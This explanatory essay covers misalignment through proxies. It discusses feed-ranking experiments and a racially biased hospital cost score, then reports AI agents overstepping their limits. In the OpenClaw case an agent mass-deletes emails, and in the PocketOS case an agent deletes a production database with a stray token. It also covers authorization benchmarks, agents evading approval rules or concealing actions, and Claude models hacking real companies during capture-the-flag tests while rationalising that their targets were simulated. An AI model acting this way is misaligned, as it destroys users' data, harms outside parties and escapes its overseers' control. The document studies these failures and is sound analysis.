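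Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to detect the same values in posts, then calculated how closely each user's ranking of the values matched the feed's, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts were slightly opposed to the users' own, at −0.15.

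The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies partly explain the mismatch. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If a user argues with posts that offend her, the ranker may learn to show her more of them. This explanation is plausible but untested. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the researchers had value labels for just 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, so the evidence about replies probably comes from a few dozen replies.

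### What happens when the feed changes

An audit shows what a ranking selects, but not whether the ranking changes people. To test this, researchers have altered the feeds of randomly chosen users, often measuring "affective polarization", which is hostility towards the opposing party. A common measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American X users. In the summer of 2024, the participants installed an extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified political posts that combined at least four of eight features, including animosity towards opponents and support for undemocratic practices. After three days without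 changes, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

A week later, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming. While using the changed feeds, people also reported less anger if they saw fewer of these posts and more anger if they saw more, but the final survey detected neither difference.

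*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Their feeds on X, Facebook and Reddit were changed using one of five rankings. One promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another inserted news from 95 sources of varied politics. Taken together, the five rankings shrank the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. The effect on the broader polarization index was 0.027 standard deviations, far smaller than the differences Milli and colleagues found between the feeds themselves. Individually, only the two rankings described here had a statistically significant effect.

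Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's ranked and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on one of the two for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made opinions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, these users were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Most of the shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on opinions.

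Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for this asymmetry. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Those who left it kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same content. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one, but it may have missed an influence that the ranked feed had already had for years. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

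Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in polarization over seven weeks, while Piccardi and colleagues detected one after seven days. The two experiments made different changes to the feed. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of people's exposure to one hostile kind of post, whereas the chronological feed that Gauthier and colleagues used was still full of politics. Piccardi and colleagues also ran their study during an election campaign and left out people who saw little politics. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments on an imitation of YouTube, with just under 9,000 people, in which more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. Seeing contempt for opponents may polarize people more than being offered a one-sided choice of videos, though no experiment has yet compared the two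 directly.

The two studies also differ on whether a gentler feed reduces engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. Stray and colleagues found that people spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook but 19 seconds more on X. They could test this only in desktop browsers, but if the increase on X holds elsewhere, X's weighted score was a poor proxy even for attention, which the company presumably wanted. People with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the rankings added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

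### Which human needs should a feed serve?

Whether Twitter's ranking failed its users in 2023 depends on what it should have given them. It worked if the goal was to keep people on the site longer. If the goal was to show them what they said they wanted, it failed on politics but did slightly better overall than a chronological feed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates several such goals, including satisfying people's revealed preferences, satisfying the preferences they would have on reflection, serving their interests and following their values. Saying only that a system should do "what people want" does not specify which of these goals it should pursue.

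Inferring what people want from their choices requires a theory of why they made them. Economists often trust these revealed preferences because people can say they want something without acting on it. If someone asks for long articles on trade policy but spends every evening watching cat videos, her viewing is evidence of what she wants. Choices also produce plenty of data. But someone who replies to a post to argue with it may not have wanted to see it. The feed also helps create the behaviour it learns from. Gauthier and colleagues' participants followed new activists after seeing what the ranking selected, so a ranker that treats those follows as independent evidence of taste is partly measuring its own influence.

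Platforms can instead ask people what they want to see. Surveys let people reject something they would have clicked on in a weak moment. Many platforms already use survey answers, and Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven platforms, who agreed that this can help keep users. But answers are scarce, and people may give the ones that make them look good. Even sincere answers can cause problems for other people. Milli and colleagues' participants asked to see less abuse of their own side, but the feed built from their answers contained as much abuse of the other side.

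Both approaches accept the user's judgement about what is good for her, which may be mistaken. The man with asthma asked for a clean floor when he needed clean air. If a feed were designed to improve welfare, lost sleep or loneliness would count as failures even if the user never complained. But somebody has to decide what welfare includes and how to measure it. Stray and colleagues found less hostility, worse experiences of the platforms and no change in well-being. Whether that is a net benefit depends on how much each result matters, and a company that decided this for millions of people would have a great deal of power over them.

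A feed also affects people who never use it, such as the target of an abusive post. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that most technical work imagines one person and one machine, leaving out the rest of society. Gabriel's own approach is to look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that preferences represent human values poorly, partly because people hold values that they cannot trade off on a single scale. It proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects have negotiated and agreed. We already judge newspaper editors this way, and think it wrong to print a false accusation because it will sell, even if every reader enjoys it.

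Nobody has assembled the people a global feed affects, and they might agree on a rule against "promoting hatred" but disagree about how it applies to nearly every post. Engineers would then have to turn the rule into a score, which would be another proxy. One of Stray and colleagues' rankings, for example, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. It did not significantly reduce polarization by itself, and people spent less time on X. A model's prediction of what both parties would like is also very different from an agreement between them.

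Clicks and survey answers are probably better treated as evidence of people's welfare than as targets to maximise. Agreed norms can then limit what a company may do to users and bystanders in pursuit of that welfare. Hard choices would remain, but X's engineers could make part of this change now by giving less weight to replies that are likely to be angry. Users can press "not interested" or choose the chronological feed, though the experiment on X suggests that switching back may not undo what they have already picked up. Outsiders can read the published weights, but without the company's help they have to use browser extensions to test the weights' effects.

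### The hospital score that predicted cost

A proxy can do serious harm even when no agent pursues it. US hospitals and insurers use commercial programs to find patients with complex health needs, who then get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such program, which affected millions of patients, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

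The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was. Sick people usually cost more, so the proxy looked good by some tests of accuracy. But Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them. Suppose two patients have the same diabetes and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. A program that offers help to anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 will accept the first and turn away the second, even if it predicts both costs exactly.

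Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the study among real cases of AI misaligned with human values.

The score has much less claim to agency than the feed. Like Franklin and Graesser's payroll program, it takes in a record, produces a number and stops. A clerk with a printed table of past spending could have ranked the patients the same way and done the same harm. The departure from patients' needs came before the program ran, when someone replaced the goal of finding the sickest patients with that of predicting medical costs.

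The developers could have corrected the score by predicting a measure of illness instead, and a hospital could have insisted on this before buying. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had more trouble spotting the problem, because a score that is too low for one patient looks like an ordinary error. The pattern shows only when someone compares the health of many Black and white patients with equal scores, and she is unlikely to have the records to do that.

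## Email and coding assistants that exceed their instructions

Language-model agents act directly, whereas the hospital program only produced a number. People connect them to mailboxes, file stores and servers, where they can delete data within seconds of misreading an instruction. They are agents in both senses of the word, because they pursue a goal and do so on behalf of a principal.

### The test inbox and the real one

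In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, a personal AI agent running on her Mac mini. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

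The larger inbox seems to have caused the failure. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run exceeds that limit, the scaffold "compacts" it by replacing the earlier part with a shorter version. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that the instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent presumably still had a request about archiving and deleting emails, along with the tools to do both. It carried on as if it had been told to delete them.

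Accounts differ on some details. The AI Incident Database's entry *Summer Yue* describes the agent only as attempting to delete emails, but adds that Yue repeatedly told it to stop. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The promise gave little assurance, because another compaction could remove it just as the first had removed her instruction.

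Yue tried to keep a human in the loop by instructing the agent, but nothing outside the model enforced her instruction, and the agent could delete emails all along. It needed only read access to make suggestions, although Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself or grant more access later. OpenClaw's developers could have protected standing instructions from compaction and provided a stop button that worked from a phone. The weeks of testing gave Yue false confidence because the small inbox didn't trigger compaction, much as the CoinRun levels didn't test what the agent would do when the coin wasn't at the end.

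### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database and the backups stored beside it with a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

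The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it found mismatched login credentials. *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, without stopping to ask for help. An account on bubbles.town adds that it searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production data.

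Judging by these accounts, the agent thought its job included removing whatever blocked the staging task. The deletion took nine seconds and Railway did not ask for confirmation, so nobody watching could have stopped it. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the data from off-site copies.

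When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it suggests that the agent had a relevant rule. Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway and the wider AI industry, with some justification. Railway could have limited the token to domains or required confirmation before deleting a volume. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't access it and stored a recent backup elsewhere.

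### What a principal leaves unsaid

Lawyers have long had to decide what an agent may do when its principal's instructions don't cover the situation. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law. Under this definition, an agent agrees to "act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". OpenClaw was working on Yue's behalf throughout, but for a time it was not under her control. The definition also requires both parties to be persons who consent to the arrangement, so a program is not strictly a legal agent, though its user relies on it in much the same way.

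A legal agent is authorized to do what the principal asked for and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, as the agent reasonably understands the request. An estate agent hired to sell a house may photograph the rooms without asking, but may not sell the furniture. Both deletions were clearly unauthorized by this standard, because Yue had expressly forbidden any action, and no reasonable contractor would think a job in staging included destroying customers' records.

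In older software, administrators set precise limits by listing which files each account can read or change. A language-model agent receives much of its authority through instructions written in prose. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's stated objective to what economists call an incomplete contract, which doesn't specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything that might happen, writing it all down would cost too much, and courts can't verify some of the things the parties care about.

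Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and encounters a vase in its path. A human worker would walk around the vase even if his contract did not mention it, because custom and law supply the missing term and he knows that people would blame him for the damage. The robot has only its reward, which does not account for the vase. Even longer contracts would always leave something out, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into machines that can work out the implied terms as people do.

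Language models are better placed than that robot to know the implied terms, because they have learned from a vast amount of writing about customs, laws and workplaces. The PocketOS agent could state the relevant rules afterwards, so it may have had less trouble knowing the implied terms than acting on them. The argument also doesn't explain what happened to Yue, whose instruction covered the situation exactly. She would have needed a way to make sure the agent still had the instruction.

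### AuthorizationBench

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks that tests whether agents stay within the authority their users give them. Each task has an "authorization contract" that specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that would exceed it. In one example, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the right fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The benchmark records both that the agent completed the task and that it exceeded its authorization.

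The researchers built 44 tasks from cases documented in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They made the other 242 by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure in an existing task. Each task contains something that could lead the agent to exceed its instructions. The instruction might be vague, the permitted route might take more steps than a shortcut, or someone without authority might make an unauthorized action sound reasonable. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a planted command or a forged approval.

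The test environment did not block the forbidden action, but it always left an authorized way to finish the task. A language model played the user and replied only when the agent contacted it. It agreed to proposals that stayed within the instruction and refused others.

The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's own scaffold, and the highest was 26.6%, for the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM 5.3 in the same scaffold. For some models, the rate also varied by scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in about 14% of runs in two scaffolds and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

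Agents overstepped in 1,209 of the 6,327 runs they completed, or 19.1%. Overall, the rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents could also overstep and still fail the task. In one run, the user asked for a target figure from the agent's workspace. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then reached the limit of 35 steps.

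To test whether agents hold back when overstepping would do damage, the researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in what the forbidden action would affect. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, for instance by losing important data, and in 20.8% when it would not. The difference was not statistically significant. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash took the action clearly less often when it could cause harm.

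Oversteps matter even when they do no harm. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who asks for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has already deleted a few promotional emails she didn't need. She has lost nothing of value, but she now knows that the agent does not reliably wait for her approval. She has to check everything it does or accept the risk, and she may have to answer for its actions at work. Agents were about as likely to overstep when the result was harmful as when it was harmless, so luck may explain much of the difference between what happened to her and what happened to Yue. Counting only the oversteps that caused damage would have missed 36.6% of those in the benchmark.

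Another 87 pairs compared ordinary pressures with malicious ones. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted a command or forged an approval. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure. This may be partly because developers have worked hard to make models resist planted commands. An agent that takes a convenient shortcut also looks much more like a helpful one. A company that protects its agents only against attackers will miss a good deal of this behaviour.

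Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This association persists after adjustment for the model, scaffold, reasoning effort and subject area, but agents may ask more often when a boundary is easy to notice, and they might have respected such a boundary without asking. The simulated user was also ideal, because it always replied and was meant to refuse every overstep it was asked to approve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only studies with real people can show whether asking keeps agents in bounds.

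The overall rate may also overstate or understate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known temptation, and most everyday errands contain none, so the rate doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one overstep. But they counted only the oversteps listed in each contract, and they intended each run to last at most five minutes. Agents that work for hours have more opportunities to overstep, and they are more likely to exceed the text limit, as Yue's did.

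### Does it help to state the limits?

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user had authorized. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped at a rate of 17.1% without the statement and never with it. The oversteps that Qu and colleagues describe include deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials and rewriting settings the user never mentioned.

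Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model the agents shared. The full study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. Agents with permissive scaffolds overstepped much more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

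Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent with a written boundary stops inferring the limits of its task and matches its actions to the text. A test that spells out the limits will therefore make agents look more careful than they are. The result is fairly encouraging for users, because it means a clear statement of the limits works, at least while the agent still has it. But users can only state the limits they think of. A developer asking for a small change in staging is unlikely to think of telling the agent not to use a token from another file and delete the company's records.

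A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), used a program to search for scenarios that bring out this behaviour. In one, the user asked the agent only to move an old database to a new format, and all four combinations of agent and model shown leaked the production credentials. Across 20 combinations, agents overstepped in 19.51% of tasks. This rate can't be meaningfully compared with AuthorizationBench's 19.2%, because each depends on how tempting the researchers made their tasks. *SNARE* also notes that common tests of coding ability count a task as a success even if the agent did unauthorized things along the way, so developers who use these tests to train or choose models have little reason to notice such actions.

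### Approval prompts in practice

The obvious remedy is to have software make the agent wait for approval, rather than relying on a sentence in its instructions. Claude Code did this by default until August 2026, asking the user before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users turned on automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions, and that people who had used the program 750 times did so in over 40%.

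Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong, though watching would not have saved PocketOS's database. The interpretation is plausible, but the reasons for interrupting don't suggest that users were mainly guarding against unauthorized actions. Users interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%).

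In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users who keep the permission prompts approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. To test this, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

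The testers had less to lose than Crane did because they weren't working on their own projects, and they might have read more carefully if they had been. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automatic check the default. Still, these weaknesses probably don't explain such a large gap, and the decline over a session is consistent with people answering the same question all day. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine, may have contributed to the decline.

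People use their judgement when asked about something that matters. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users can see from a plan how the agent has interpreted its task, and both the OpenClaw and PocketOS agents misinterpreted theirs. A few questions about plans and irreversible steps would probably protect users better than hundreds about single commands. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

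Irreversible steps are rare enough for this to be practical. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the sample. The true share is probably lower, because Claude made these classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

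The automatic check mainly covers actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the check stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control. It might well have stopped the PocketOS deletion too. But it is less suited to catching the harmless oversteps in AuthorizationBench, such as tidying something the user wanted left alone. It also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test.

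Permissions work whether or not anyone is watching and however the model interprets its task. A token that can only change web domains cannot delete a database. The weakness is that broad permissions are convenient. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched the permission checks off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Narrow permissions also take work to set up, and someone has to predict what the agent will need. They are therefore another incomplete contract, but leaving out a permission usually just delays the work, while an agent that lacks a necessary prohibition can destroy a company's records.

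### Counting cases outside the laboratory

Benchmarks can't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tries to track this through social media. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. Programs search X for posts that mention AI along with words suggesting deception or disobedience, and keep only those with a screenshot or a link to a conversation. After an initial screening, they score each case from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that users or developers did not intend) or related behaviour. Once duplicates are removed, reports that score at least 5 count as incidents.

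Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in a set of more than 183,000 transcripts. The term can cover a single action against the user's intentions, even if the agent hid nothing. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion does not seem to explain the whole rise.

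Recorded incidents have continued to increase, from 158 in June to 306 in July, and have reached 1,664 so far in 2026, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August figures. Most caused no significant harm, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), though a growing share fell into the more severe categories. Some agents had imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission, a way to get around an approval rule without breaking into any system.

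In another case, an OpenClaw agent working for an Australian gym member removed somebody else from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The user didn't know it was doing this. The agent later apologised but could not put the other person back. The user got what the request would produce if it were carried out without limits, and the person who lost the place could not instruct the agent or stop it.

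The Observatory believes its count is too low, because an incident is included only if someone notices it, recognises its importance and posts about it on X. Most of the posts come from software developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a narrower test and lists only 44 cases, in all of which the agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent went beyond its task and acted to conceal what it had done or avoid detection.

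The trend may still be unreliable even though incidents are undercounted. People can fake screenshots, though not links to conversations, and publicity about one incident may encourage people to post others. More importantly, many more people now use agents. Claude Code's user base alone doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so the number of incidents could have risen steeply even if each agent had become more careful. To tell whether agents overstep more often per task, the Observatory would need to know how many tasks people give them, and only the companies that run the agents have those records.

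## The 2026 security tests in which Claude attacked real companies

AI companies have complete records of their own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, coordinating over several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

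In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that the earlier search had missed. It published an assessment of all four on 9 September. A further search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a standard way to measure hacking ability. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic mistakenly told Claude that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it adds to its public products, to measure what the models could do.

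### What the models were after

Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package in a public repository. It needed an account to publish the package and an email address to open the account, and getting an email address seemed to require a phone number. It spent much of the run looking for a phone number and, for a while, for money to pay for one. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

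An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then looked for the flag elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account.

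An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that it could no longer do the task and tried to end the run, but the command didn't work. It tried to stop seven more times. Meanwhile, it kept searching and entered an outsider's machine. Anthropic has studied this incident less than the others and finds it less worrying, largely because of those attempts to stop.

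In every case the model was still looking for the flag. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a further goal, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. Like the email and coding assistants, the models were agents in both senses, with Anthropic as their principal. The instructions were partly at fault, because they contained a false statement and, much like an incomplete contract, did not state the limits of the exercise. The models then assumed whatever let them continue. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented this by testing the connection beforehand, or stopped it sooner by watching the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

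### Two readings of the same events

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment means that a model reliably acts as people intend. On this reading, the models had behaved fairly reasonably given false information. They had been told that they were offline, and security exercises often include realistic details, so such details were weak evidence that a target was a real company. Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 had gone, but it was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised that its target was a real company.

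By 31 August the company had moved some way from this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. In its September assessment, Anthropic called the alignment problems biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence selectively to justify what one is doing, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

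Anthropic's July interpretation relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as what the model believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the chain of thought alone.

In one test, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described incoming evidence this way in only 1% of its actions.

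That comparison probably overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the model in the run was working on a different task. Unlike the copies, that model had also read an instruction saying there was no internet, which would lead even a careful person to discount some of the signs. Still, a careful person would have checked at some point, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Security exercises also don't usually require anyone to search for cryptocurrency.

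Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That rate fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the package went out, though the evidence had not become more reassuring. The answers also changed abruptly when the scaffold compacted the earlier text, the process that had lost Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent. The rate fell to almost zero after one compaction and rose back to about 40% after the next.

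Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). When it acknowledged possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the acknowledgment and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or narrowed what it was doing in only 7%.

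The evidence from inside the model is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activity into sentences to examine 234 actions for which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation. For 19% of them, the tool produced text indicating that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

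Resampling tests more directly what guided the models. A researcher cuts the record of a run at a chosen point, edits what the model has just read, and lets the model continue from there many times. The researcher then counts how often the model still takes the action being studied. This applies the idea behind the mouse experiments to a single decision in a long run.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had published the package because it thought it was in a simulation. If so, evidence against a simulation should have made it less willing to publish. The test re-ran the moment when the model was about to commit to the plan. When nothing was changed, the model wrote in about 11% of re-runs that its target might be real. When there were stronger signs of a real system, it wrote this in 88%. It went ahead with the plan in about 45% of re-runs in both conditions.

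But when the model was told outright that the machine was on the public internet, it never continued along its original route, although in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So whether the target was real made some difference to what the model did. But it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop, when a strong suspicion should have been enough. A driver who stops at a crossing only when he is sure someone is on it is reckless in the same way, whatever he sincerely believes.

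Reminding Mythos 5 of its limits became less effective within a few turns. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time if the message came immediately before its next action, 55% of the time with one turn in between, and 40% with three. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. This suggests that a sentence in the prompt can't be relied on to restrain an agent for hours, even if compaction leaves the sentence intact.

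Resampling also has weaknesses. The edited evidence may look odd to the model, and in longer re-runs another copy of Claude had to invent the responses of outside systems. A re-run that starts late also includes everything the model has already done, so some of the bad behaviour may only be the model continuing its earlier actions. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

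### How the three models differed

When asked whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorization to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network and recognised the name. When Anthropic asked who exactly had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. It raised that question unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs.

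Claude's behaviour matched this account. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited re-runs, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs Claude only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

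The research model tried harder than the others to find out where it was. It ran a series of tests and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this part, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. A separate copy, shown the evidence piece by piece, judged 66% of it to be real, compared with 31% in the model's own reasoning at the time.

This was the model whose decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July. That decision now looks lucky, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs that started from the point where it had recognised a real company. It might have stopped later, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was. The research model also seems to have carried on partly because it had no way to quit. When Anthropic gave it a command to end a broken task without penalty, it always used the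 command within four turns of finding its target gone.

| | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about the target | Simulated | Part of a simulated internet, until it recognised a real company | Real, but part of the exercise |
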